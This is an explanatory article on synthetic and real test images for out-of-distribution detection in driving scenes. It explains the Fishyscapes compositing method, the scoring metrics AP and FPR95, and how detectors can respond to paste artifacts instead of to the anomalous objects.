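# Synthetic and Real Test Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Street Scenes

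## What the tests measure and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing when an input to a machine-learning system is of a kind absent from its training data. In street scenes, the system is usually a neural network that labels camera images for a driverless car, and the inputs of concern are unfamiliar objects, such as a deer, a mattress that fell off a truck, or a sheet of plastic. Researchers test detectors on images that contain such objects, with every pixel of the object marked by hand. Photographs of this kind are scarce, so many test images are partly or wholly artificial, and critics doubt that scores on them predict performance on real roads. Some of the gap between synthetic and real scores comes from how the scores are calculated rather than from the images, so this section explains the scoring rules first.

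### Nineteen classes and no other answer

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes. For street scenes, the usual list comes from Cityscapes, a dataset that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded video from a car in 50 cities, most of them German, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators then labelled 5,000 frames in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per frame. The annotation scheme has 30 classes, but Cordts and colleagues dropped the rarest and kept 19 for evaluation. Eight cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck, train), three cover the ground (road, sidewalk, terrain), and six cover structures along the street (building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign, traffic light). The last two are sky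 and vegetation. Delić, Runtas and colleagues still use these 19 classes to train *SAFe*, a detector from September 2026.

Cityscapes has no class for animals. It labels them "void", along with luggage, chairs and movable trash bins, and void pixels are ignored in both training and scoring. A network trained on Cityscapes may therefore have seen the occasional dog, but its training never corrected its predictions for those pixels.

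For each pixel the network computes one number per class, a logit, which may be any size. A function called softmax turns the 19 logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_19))

The probabilities add up to one, so the network must divide them among familiar classes even when the image shows an unknown animal. Most of the probability tends to go to a single class, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. A class whose logit is 4 higher than another's gets about 55 times its probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class a probability of 91% on average when the input was random noise. The opening figure of *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem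 in a street scene, where a strong segmentation network labels a tiger "person" with high confidence. A car should still brake for a "person", but if the network had labeled the tiger "road", the planning software would have had no cue to slow down.

### From a score to an alarm

Like earlier benchmarks, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of real photographs, defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour the network never saw is still a car. A snow-covered street is a domain shift, not an anomaly, because the look of the whole scene changes while the classes stay the same. Some cases are unclear, such as whether a rickshaw counts as a car. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reserves "anomaly" for odd members of known classes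 and calls unknown objects "out-of-distribution", but the benchmarks mostly treat the two terms as synonyms.

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, a number that is higher where it rates an anomaly more likely. A threshold turns scores into alarms: every pixel above it counts as flagged. The simplest score reuses the softmax output. It is the maximum softmax probability with a minus sign in front, so that low confidence becomes a high score. Here it is for three made-up pixels, with every logit not listed set to zero:

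| Pixel | Largest logits | Top probability | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | car 9, truck 5, bus 4 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| Dog | person 5, rider 4, vegetation 3 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Edge between road and sidewalk | road 6, sidewalk 6 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

A threshold of −0.8 flags the dog but not the car. It also flags the edge of the sidewalk, which scores higher than the dog even though nothing unusual is there, because the network gives similar probabilities to two ordinary classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found such false alarms along the outlines of objects in driving images. They proposed MaxLogit, which uses the negative of the largest raw logit as the score. It gives −9 for the car, −5 for the dog and −6 for the sidewalk edge, so the dog now scores highest. MaxLogit also beat the softmax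 score on both of their street-scene test sets. Neither score separates the dog from the car if the dog's "person" logit happens to be 9, as high as the car's largest logit.

### Precision, recall and the two headline numbers

At a fixed threshold, each scored pixel falls into one of four categories. An anomalous pixel is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if the detector misses it. A normal pixel is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't.

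- Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous pixels caught.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP), which some papers call AuPRC or AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because anomalous pixels are so few, and also report FPR95 because safety applications need high recall.

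A method can score well on AP and badly on FPR95. Shoeb and colleagues list sixteen methods on a cleaned-up version of Lost and Found, a set of real photographs of small obstacles on German roads. One method, LR, has the second-best AP, 83.7, but an FPR95 of 100%. LR builds on Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects when prompted with their locations, so objects without a prompt get no outline. The FPR95 is probably so high because more than 5% of the anomalous pixels are in such objects, and LR reaches 95% recall only by flagging the entire image. This barely affects AP, which averages over all levels of recall and gives little weight to the last few percent.

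Papers also differ in whether they pool pixels across images. Shoeb and colleagues pool all pixels in a test set and compute each metric once, so an image with a large anomaly counts more than an image with a small one. Hendrycks and colleagues compute the metrics for each image and average them, because the pixels of all the images together would not fit in memory. AP figures from the two procedures are not comparable, even on the same images.

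### Why the share of anomalous pixels matters

Write p for the share of scored pixels that are anomalous. Out of all scored pixels, a detector rightly flags a fraction p × TPR and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − p) × FPR, which gives

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Take a detector that catches 95% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and count per million scored pixels:

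| Share anomalous (p) | Anomalous pixels caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 136,800 | 42,800 | 76% |
| 2.5% | 23,750 | 48,750 | 33% |
| 0.3% | 2,850 | 49,850 | 5% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Only the number of anomalous pixels changes, while the number of false positives stays at nearly fifty thousand. To restore 33% precision in the last row, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

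These shares come from actual test sets. The highest is from the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where animals and odd vehicles often fill much of the picture. The other two are from Fishyscapes. FS Static, which has objects pasted into street photographs, has 2.5%, and FS Lost & Found, which has real obstacles, has 0.3%. AP is computed from precision, so it also depends on p. A detector that assigns scores at random gets an AP equal to p. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that the base rate "greatly influences" this metric.

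Comparing AP directly across datasets can be misleading, as Blum and colleagues' results for the maximum softmax probability show. From FS Static to the real images of FS Lost & Found, the method's AP drops from 12.9 to 1.8, while its FPR95 worsens only modestly, from 39.8% to 44.8%. Its AP is roughly five or six times the chance level on both sets, so most of the drop comes from the change in p. Dividing AP by its chance level does not make scores comparable in general, because AP cannot exceed 100. A perfect detector would score 40 times the chance level on FS Static and more than 300 times the chance level on FS Lost & Found.

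FPR95 does not depend on p, the share of scored pixels that are anomalous, so it is safer to compare across test sets. It still depends on which normal pixels are scored. Void pixels are excluded, and their share of the image varies widely. Chan and colleagues report that anomalies cover 0.12% of the image area in both Lost and Found and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. But only about 15% of the area is scored in Lost and Found, compared with about 39% in the obstacle track, so anomalies make up about 0.8% and 0.3% of the scored pixels, respectively.

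De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. They ran one model on the Lost and Found images and scored it twice, first on the road region as usual and then on the full frame with nothing ignored. AP fell from 87.46 to 0.20, barely above chance, and FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. The smaller p accounts for a little of this change, but most of it comes from false alarms away from the road. De Martino and colleagues treat the labels as complete, whereas Blum and colleagues describe the original annotations as covering only the obstacles and, coarsely, the road. Some of the false alarms may therefore lie on things that are outside the 19 classes. Even so, an AP near 90 on this test set measures performance only on the road surface.

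### Counting objects instead of pixels

Pixel metrics also give large objects more weight than small ones. Suppose an image contains an overturned trailer of 100,000 pixels and four boxes of 1,000 pixels each. A detector that outlines the trailer perfectly, misses all the boxes and raises no false alarms has a recall of 96% and an FPR95 of zero, even though it missed four of the five objects.

Chan and colleagues therefore added a score that counts components, meaning connected groups of pixels with the same label. For each true component they take all predicted components that touch it and divide the overlap by the union of the two. Pixels of the union that belong to some other true object do not count, so a single predicted blob over two neighbouring boxes incurs no penalty for merging them. If the result, the sIoU, exceeds a threshold τ, the object counts as found (TP), and otherwise as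 missed (FN). A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) when the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies is τ or less. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

and the final figure averages F1 over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75. The detector in the trailer example gets 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33.

In practice, methods score much lower on component-wise F1 than on AP. On the anomaly track in 2021, the best method had an AP of 85.5 and a component-wise F1 of 34.5, while maximum softmax probability had 28.0 and 5.9. Delić and colleagues have since reported APs close to the maximum, with 95.9 on the anomaly track and 95.5 on the obstacle track.

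F1 requires a single threshold to turn scores into regions, and the benchmark's default is the threshold that works best on the test labels. Shoeb and colleagues object that no such labels are available on the road, and that this choice makes a detector look more robust than it is if its performance drops sharply when the threshold changes slightly. They also object to the default removal of small predicted regions, under 50 pixels on the obstacle track, because it hides scattered false alarms and can delete correct detections of small objects. Entrants may submit their own regions instead, so these objections apply to the default method rather than to counting objects in general.

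### Four kinds of test image, three questions

*ClimaOoD* (2025), a work on synthetic training data, argues for making anomalies artificially because real ones are rare, unpredictable and different from place to place. To make a composited image, researchers cut an object out of one picture and paste it into a real street photograph. A rendered image comes entirely from a graphics engine or driving simulator. An inpainted image is a real photograph in which a generative model has painted a new object into a chosen region. A real test image is a photograph of an object that was physically in the scene.

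Whether the first three can stand in for the fourth is really three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

Anyone who wants to state how often a detector will fail needs to know whether its score on a synthetic test predicts its score on a real one. Delić and colleagues' detector has an AP of 99.6 on the synthetic FS Static and 81.3 on the real FS Lost & Found. The base rate again explains some of that gap, but it cannot explain why FPR95 rises from 0.004% to 11.0%.

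Someone choosing between detectors mainly needs the ranking to be right, even if the scores are wrong. The same paper compares three detectors on both sets. Without post-processing, UNO, SAFe and PixOOD reach an AP of 98.0, 97.5 and 96.6 on the pasted objects, and 81.8, 60.4 and 40.6 on the real obstacles. The order is the same, but the gap between first and last grows from 1.4 points to 41. After a post-processing step that groups pixels into segments, SAFe leads UNO on the pasted objects, 99.6 to 99.4, but trails it on the real ones, 81.3 to 89.1. Three methods are far too few for a general conclusion, since two random rankings of three methods match one time in six. Studies with more methods use a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similar the rankings on two test sets are. The base rate can also affect the ranking. A detector with almost no false alarms at low recall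 and very many at high recall may score below a steadier one when anomalies are common, but above it when they are rare.

The remaining question is whether a synthetic test reveals the same failures that occur on real images, including which objects a detector misses and what triggers its false alarms. Engineers need this information most when repairing a detector, and AP does not provide it. Two detectors with an AP of 80 may fail on different things, one on animals at the roadside and the other on dark debris in shadow. Similarly, one detector could have the same AP on a synthetic and a real test set, but miss pasted dogs in the first and planks on the road in the second.

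## How objects are pasted into street photographs

Fishyscapes contains two sets of composited images. FS Static uses objects from an existing photo collection and stays fixed, while FS Web uses objects from the internet and changes every three months. Blum and colleagues describe how they made both, including several steps meant to stop detectors from exploiting the editing.

### Making an FS Static image

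Each background is a photograph from the Cityscapes validation set, so it resembles the pictures that most street-scene networks train on. Blum and colleagues count the photographs' limited variety as an advantage, because it lets them make sure that none already contains the kinds of object they want to paste. They exclude the original's void pixels from the scoring, since a real dog or suitcase in the background would be a borderline anomaly. Cityscapes has 500 validation photographs and FS Static has 1,030 images, so each photograph serves as a background about twice on average.

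The objects come from Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. The anomalies belong to twelve classes that do not occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Objects are discarded if they are cut off by the edge of the picture or too small to see.

Blum and colleagues paste each object at a random size and position, anywhere in the image except over the visible part of the recording car. Mammals appear more often in the lower half, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. They allow such varied positions because they want every pixel to have a similar chance of being anomalous. If all the objects stood on the road, a detector could improve its results just by giving that area higher anomaly scores.

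The next step adjusts the cut-out to match the look of Cityscapes photographs. It follows earlier work that inserted computer-generated cars into street scenes, but leaves out shadows and lighting. Computing either requires the object's three-dimensional shape, which a flat cut-out doesn't provide. A pasted horse therefore casts no shadow, and if the sun lit its left side in the original picture, that side stays bright whatever the light in the street.

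Finally, some images get artificial fog, which makes the task harder and also obstructs a form of cheating. The Cityscapes photographs are public, so a program could find the original of each test image, subtract it, and report whatever remains as the anomaly. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, part of a software library for testing detectors, shows how simple this is. The public Fishyscapes files store only the difference between the composite and the original. The code adds that difference to the Cityscapes photograph and marks every pixel where the difference is not zero as anomalous. Fog changes the background too, so subtraction no longer isolates the object.

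The fog protects only partly against cheating, because some images have none. It also comes from Foggy Cityscapes, a published dataset that a cheating program could store too. And the fog creates a new clue, because Blum and colleagues add it only to the normal pixels, so the pasted object stays clear while its surroundings are foggy.

### Why the benchmark uses pasted objects

Labelling street photographs by hand is slow, and a test set that changes several times a year would need that work again each time. Pasting objects into labelled photographs avoids this work because the outline of the object and the class of every background pixel are already known. The mask covers exactly the pixels the paste altered, including any half-transparent ones along the edge.

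A graphics engine could also generate new images and label them automatically, and it would correctly render the shadows and the contact with the ground. But it needs textured 3D models, which are much scarcer than photographs of objects.

Another advantage is that the background resembles the detector's training data. A detector may raise false alarms because a scene looks different from the images it was trained on. Blum and colleagues saw this in FS Lost & Found, their subset of real images, which shows housing areas, industrial areas and parking lots. Cityscapes backgrounds rule out this cause, except in the images with fog, so the test comes closer to isolating the detector's response to the object.

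### Hidden labels

The 1,000 test images of FS Static are secret, and only 30 images are public. Blum and colleagues give a general reason for this secrecy. If both the normal images and the test anomalies were public, an entrant could train a classifier to tell the two apart. That classifier could score as well as a detector that responds to anything unlike the normal images, but it might fail on any other object.

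The public images are for tuning only. There are just 30 of them, and their objects do not appear in the hidden set, so that entrants cannot learn the pasting procedure from examples. However, such a small set gives only a rough estimate of the hidden score. One of the benchmark's own detectors, which flags pixels whose internal features are rare in the training data, had an AP of 36.0 on the public images and 52.5 on the hidden ones. Blum and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods was mostly the same on both sets.

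### FS Web and its new objects

Even a hidden test set contains a fixed selection of objects, so over time the leading methods may be those that happen to suit those objects. FS Web addresses this by replacing the objects. A script searches the internet by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with a transparent background, which are in effect already cut out. The script drops small pictures, and a person then removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. The March 2019 version has 49 million anomalous pixels, compared with 45 million in FS Static.

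Entrants submit a program instead of a file of predictions, and the organizers run it on each new version of FS Web. They score a method only on pictures collected after its submission, so developers cannot tune a detector to the objects in the test. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) explains that, under this rule, its detector, SynBoost, had a result for the October 2020 version and none for earlier ones.

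Pictures from the internet vary more in colour and quality than those in Pascal VOC, so they need more adjustment. Blum and colleagues list seven steps, some of which they added or changed in June 2019:

| Step | Likely effect | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the border of the object | Hides the hard edge of the cut-out | March 2019 |
| Shift the object's brightness towards that of the pixels it covers | Stops a bright object from standing out in a dark street | March 2019 |
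| Shift the object's colours towards those of the street photograph | Reduces differences between cameras | June 2019, replacing another colour adjustment |
| Add radial motion blur | Imitates the streaks caused by driving forward | June 2019 |
| Add blur that depends on the position in the image | Imitates the softness of distant objects | June 2019 |
| Add colour noise | Imitates the grain of a camera sensor | March 2019 |
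| Add a glow | Imitates overexposure | June 2019 |

None of these steps adds a shadow on the road or changes the direction of the light. Some detectors' scores changed sharply between the March and June versions, which suggests that those detectors had been responding to the editing.

### Precautions against detecting the edit

Blum and colleagues included the real photographs of FS Lost & Found in Fishyscapes partly so that they could compare results on real and synthetic data and identify methods that detect the image editing instead of the anomaly. A detector that does well on pasted objects and badly on real ones may be detecting the editing, but the difference could also arise because the real objects are much smaller and the streets are different.

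From January 2020 the organizers also pasted familiar objects into FS Web. Each image randomly receives either an anomaly or an object cut from the Cityscapes training photographs, such as a car, a person or a bus. The familiar object counts as normal, so a detector that reacts to any pasted object raises false alarms. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), describes this as a way to check whether a method merely detects a change of domain.

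Pasted familiar objects are a useful but imperfect control. They don't go through the random placement and colour adjustment that the anomalies do, and they come from the same dataset as the background. A detector that responds to odd colours or impossible positions could therefore ignore a pasted car and still flag a pasted sofa because of its colour or position, not because it is unfamiliar.

The change also makes scores on FS Web harder to compare with scores on FS Static, because images with only a familiar object contain no anomalous pixels. Six of the seven methods that Di Biase and colleagues list have a lower AP on the October 2020 version of FS Web than on FS Static. SynBoost's AP falls from 72.6 to 61.3, but its FPR95 barely changes, from 18.8% to 18.9%, a pattern that a smaller share of anomalous pixels would produce. The AP of Outlier Head, a method trained on example anomalies,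 falls from 84.0 to 64.0, and its FPR95 rises from 10.3% to 18.8%. The share of anomalous pixels cannot explain that rise, so either the new objects or the different pasting made the task harder for Outlier Head.

### The objection that such images are unrealistic

In 2021 Chan and colleagues objected that synthetic anomalies look unrealistic and poorly represent what a car may meet on real roads. Hermann Blum, one of that paper's four lead authors, had also led Fishyscapes with Paul-Edouard Sarlin. They made the criticism in one sentence, without an experiment, and applied it to both the pasted images of Fishyscapes and the rendered images of CAOS, the benchmark of Hendrycks and colleagues. They do not specify what is unrealistic. It could be the objects' appearance, placement, size or selection, and the case against FS Static is stronger on some of these than on others.

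The strongest objection to pasting is that the objects look unrealistic. A pasted object keeps the lighting of its original photograph, casts no shadow and may stand out clearly in fog. Bogdoll and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2021 paper, write that pasting mixes two domains and leads to unrealistic results. They add that good performance on synthetic data does not imply reliability on real data.

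Di Biase and colleagues tested SynBoost with and without a final step that averages its output with simpler measures of the network's uncertainty. The step raised AP from 57 to 62 on FS Static and lowered it from 58 to 55 on the real images. They think the uncertainty measures help more on FS Static because pasted objects are easier to detect. But the standard deviations between training runs were 5 to 9 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

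FS Static often places objects where they could not physically be. Sheep are more likely to be pasted into the lower half of the picture, but one can still appear against the front of a house. Pasted objects also lie on top of everything else in the picture, so they are never partly hidden behind a parked car, as a real object may be. Bogdoll and colleagues criticize implausible positions and sizes in two other test sets, WD-Pascal (animals pasted into street photographs) and StreetHazards (the rendered part of CAOS), but note that such sights can occur on billboards.

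Random placement stops detectors from learning where anomalies tend to be. But it also means that AP on FS Static gives the same weight to a dog on a rooftop as to an equally large dog in the lane ahead, although a driverless car has to brake only for the dog in the lane.

The objects in FS Static are within the size range of those in real test sets. FS Static has 45 million anomalous pixels, or about 45,000 per image, which is 2% of the image. If each image has one anomaly, the average object is about sixteen times as large as in the public part of FS Lost & Found, where Chan and colleagues put the average at 0.13% of the image, and half as large as in their own anomaly track, where the average is 4.12%.

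A stronger criticism of FS Static is that the sizes of pasted objects do not match their positions. In a real photograph, an object farther down the road appears smaller and higher in the frame, but in FS Static a bottle may be as tall as the car beside it. The dataset also excludes very small objects, so it provides little evidence of whether a method can detect debris while it is still far enough away for a car to stop.

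The choice of objects can also be criticised. A street could plausibly contain hazards such as a loose dog or a sofa that fell off a trailer, but not an aeroplane or a boat, unless it is on a trailer or in the sky. By contrast, Bogdoll and colleagues consider the 42 objects in Lost and Found realistic for a street.

Pasting, however, compares well in variety with the real images available in 2019. Chan and colleagues count only seven kinds of anomaly in the public part of FS Lost & Found, whereas FS Static has twelve classes and FS Web draws on an open-ended supply of objects. They acknowledge that Fishyscapes added synthetic images to make up for this lack of diversity. They instead collected more varied photographs, with 26 kinds of anomaly in one track and 31 kinds of obstacle in the other.

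### Fishyscapes in 2026

It is unclear whether the organizers still accept programs for the hidden tests in 2026, but researchers still use FS Static. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among its test sets, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports results on the public validation images.

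VL-Anomaly, the detector in the latter work, has an FPR95 of 2.3% and an AuROC of 98.7 on FS Static, 0.4 points above its predecessor. AuROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. Blum and colleagues had rejected this metric for Fishyscapes because normal pixels far outnumber anomalous ones. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell good detectors apart on FS Static. Delić and colleagues use a newer benchmark, OoDIS, which adds labels for individual objects to the real images of FS Lost & Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan and does not include FS Static.

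Results on the public images also depend on which edition a researcher downloads. The pytorch-ood library offers three, labeled "not blended", "slightly blended" and "well blended", and uses "well blended" by default. A detector that responds to hard edges could score much better on the "not blended" edition than on the "well blended" one, so scores are comparable only within the same edition.

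## How a detector can find the paste instead of the object

A sofa pasted into a street photograph is unusual in two ways. It belongs to none of the 19 classes, and it comes from another picture. A high anomaly score on the sofa doesn't show which of these the detector responded to, so a detector that mostly responds to the editing can pass for a good anomaly detector. The argument for distrusting composited test images on this ground has four premises:

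1. Inserting an object into a photograph leaves traces.
2. In the test images, the traces lie on the anomalous pixels and nowhere else.
3. Detectors can respond to the traces.
4. Real anomalies do not have them.

If all four hold, a detector's score on composited images can overstate its ability to find real anomalies.

A hard outline is the most obvious trace of pasting, but the object may also differ from the surrounding photograph in sensor noise, sharpness, colour or compression. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* that simple pasting also produces objects with the wrong lighting, size and position. Smoothing the outline does not correct these problems.

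In FS Static, the traces of pasting coincide with the anomalies because only the anomalies come from another picture. The same was true of FS Web until January 2020, when the organizers began to paste in ordinary cars and people as well. Real anomalies lack these traces almost by definition, because light from a mattress on the road passes through the same lens to the same sensor as light from the asphalt beside it.

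It is uncertain whether detectors respond to the traces of editing, and how much these traces affect their scores. The effect is probably much larger for some detectors than for others, and largest for those that flag rare image features and those trained on pasted objects. Such differences could distort the ranking of detectors, whereas an equal increase in every score would leave it correct.

### Detectors that flag rare features

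The layers of a segmentation network turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A feature-density detector estimates how common each embedding is in the training data and flags the rare ones. Blum and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The simpler one compares an embedding with its 20 nearest neighbours from 1,000 Cityscapes training images. The other trains a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability density, on about 22 million embeddings. The flow maps an embedding z to a vector η that follows a Gaussian distribution, and the density of z is given by

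log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det(∂η/∂z)|

where the last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or compresses space around z. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(z). One variant computes it at several layers, subtracts each layer's average on the training data, and keeps the lowest result, so a pixel scores high only if its embedding is rare at every layer.

An embedding can be rare because the patch shows a horse, or because the patch is sharper, noisier or more colourful than anything the Cityscapes cameras recorded. A density model learns only what is common, and its training doesn't teach it to ignore differences in sharpness, noise or colour. Pasted images can therefore mislead it even if it was never trained on them.

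Scores based on softmax should be less affected by pasting artifacts. They use only the 19 class logits, which training pushes to depend on what an object is rather than on how grainy it looks.

### FS Web in March and June 2019

Blum and colleagues improved the blending of FS Web between March and June 2019 and ran the same detectors on both versions. The table gives their results for the main methods. The last column gives the false positive rates on the real images of FS Lost & Found.

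| Method | AP, March | AP, June | FPR95, March | FPR95, June | FPR95, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.6 | 2.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 17.7 | 17.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 44.8 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 38.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 50.4 | 36.5 | 13.7 | 33.1 | 30.0 |
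| Flow, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 34.6 | 32.9 |
| Flow, weighted layers | 73.2 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Flow, minimum over layers | 78.9 | 41.9 | 9.3 | 47.1 | 47.2 |

The flow with the minimum over layers was the best method in March, but by June its AP had fallen by almost half and its false positive rate had risen fivefold. AP fell for all five feature-density scores that Blum and colleagues tested, and stayed level or rose for the other six scores. The share of anomalous pixels can't explain the drop, because the AP of random scores shows that the share was slightly higher in June.

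The ranking also changed between March and June. The three flow methods led in March, but by June the void classifier and Bayesian DeepLab were ahead and the best flow method was fifth. Bayesian DeepLab runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs disagree. The void classifier learns an extra class from the void pixels of Cityscapes, which include unfamiliar objects such as the occasional dog or suitcase. These objects were really in the street, so the classifier had no paste traces to learn from. Its AP rose by four points when the blending improved.

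Based on false positive rates, the June version seems to have been closer to real images for the feature-density methods. For all four in the table, the June FPR95 is within about three points of the FPR95 on FS Lost & Found, whereas the March rates were far lower. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the real images were much harder than the June composites for Bayesian DeepLab. If they were also harder for the density methods, the match would have come from two errors that cancel.

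The comparison does not isolate the effect of the blending, because the June version also had new objects, which may have been harder to detect. They would have to be harder for the density methods alone, which is possible but less likely than an effect of the blending. The drop in all five scores is also weaker evidence than five independent drops would be, because all five scores use features of the same network and would tend to fail together.

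Several processing steps changed at once, so the results do not show which trace of pasting mattered. The added blur also removes real detail, such as the texture of fur, so part of the drop may come from losing evidence of the object itself. A real dog photographed from a moving car would also lose some of that detail.

Blum and colleagues took the drop as a sign that embedding methods are sensitive to visual appearance. The organizers later concluded that these methods had been detecting blending artefacts in the March version, and that the June blending had fixed this. They based this on the finding that the pasted cars and people added in January 2020 did not affect the embedding methods, although those objects are an imperfect control.

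### Learning from pasted objects

Other detectors learn what an anomaly looks like from examples, a technique called outlier exposure. Di Biase and colleagues trace its use in street scenes to work that took outliers from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Follow-up work gave the segmentation network a second output for outliers, which required retraining and made the network worse at segmentation.

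The usual recipe now starts with COCO, a general photo collection with outlined objects. Developers cut out objects of classes that Cityscapes lacks and paste them into Cityscapes training photographs. If x is the street photograph, o the picture with the object and m a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the training image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · o

Developers label the pixels under the mask "anomaly" and then fine-tune a network that can already label streets. One well-known method, RPL, uses 46,751 COCO objects. This approach is still common. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* describes it as a common strategy but proposes a detector that doesn't need such training.

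Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, use a loss that shows what the fine-tuning rewards. They treat each of the 19 logits as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, such as "is this pixel road?", and train the network to answer no to all of them on pasted pixels. For one pasted pixel the loss is

L = (1/K) · Σ log(1 + exp(s · z_k))

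where the sum runs over the K largest logits z_k, with K = 5 and s = 2. A large positive logit is expensive and a negative one costs almost nothing. Take the dog from the first section, with logits of 5 for "person", 4 for "rider", 3 for "vegetation" and 0 for everything else. Its loss is about 5.1. If training pushes all its logits down to −2, the loss falls to 0.02 and the dog's MaxLogit score rises from −5 to 2. The full training objective averages this loss over all pasted pixels and adds it, with a small weight, to the ordinary segmentation loss on the rest of the image.

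The formula lowers the logits wherever someone pasted an object, regardless of what the object is, so the network can use any feature that separates those pixels from the others. It could learn to recognize that an object fits no known class, but it could also learn to recognize the noise, colours or edges of a COCO cut-out, which may well be easier.

A network that learned the easier cue would still do well on FS Static, because the objects there, like those in training, come from a general photo collection and are pasted into Cityscapes photographs. The network's developers could not detect the problem from its low training loss or high test score.

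FS Static also favours COCO-trained detectors through its choice of objects. COCO has labels for all twelve FS Static object classes, so a detector may already have been trained on dogs, sofas and boats as anomalies. A high score can therefore reflect familiar object types as well as familiar editing traces.

Results that Xia and colleagues list from the hidden test sets fit the expectation that training on pasted objects helps most when the test objects are also pasted. PEBAL, a 2022 method, trains on pasted COCO objects, while SynBoost uses the void pixels of Cityscapes as its outliers. On the synthetic FS Static, PEBAL's AP is 92.4 and SynBoost's is 72.6. On the real FS Lost & Found, the two are almost level at 44.2 and 43.2, and SynBoost is ahead on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC). But the two methods differ in much more than their training outliers, and Mask2Anomaly, which also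 trains on pasted objects, has a higher AP than SynBoost on all four test sets.

### Making the pasted objects look like the street

If a network learns to detect traces of pasting in its training images, removing some of those traces should improve its results on real images. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023. They observed that COCO and Cityscapes photographs differ visibly in style, and argued that a network can use this difference as a shortcut that won't help it on real roads.

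Their remedy uses a generative model trained on Cityscapes. An encoder separates a picture's style from its content, and a generator redraws the COCO object in the style of a Cityscapes photograph. They then paste the redrawn object at a random position. The object's position and size can still be wrong, but its colours and texture are closer to those of the street.

On the real images of FS Lost & Found, aligning the style raised the AP of the MaxLogit score from 51.8 to 67.4 and lowered its FPR95 from 12.6% to 9.4%. Zhang and colleagues tried five anomaly scores, and the AP of each rose by 16 to 21 points. They retrained only the classification head, the last part of the network, so any style shortcut must have used features the network had already learned when it was trained only to label streets. That fits the FS Web results, where detectors based on such features seemed to respond to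 the blending.

The gain is large, but it doesn't prove that a shortcut was the cause. Redrawing an object with a generator also changes its details, and training on objects in the right style might help even a network that did not use style as a cue before. Zhang and colleagues did not report results on FS Static, so it is unknown whether alignment would have helped less there, as the shortcut explanation predicts. On Road Anomaly, a set of 60 real images from more varied places, their full method's AP stayed below 50. They suspect that the unfamiliar look of whole scenes was the main obstacle.

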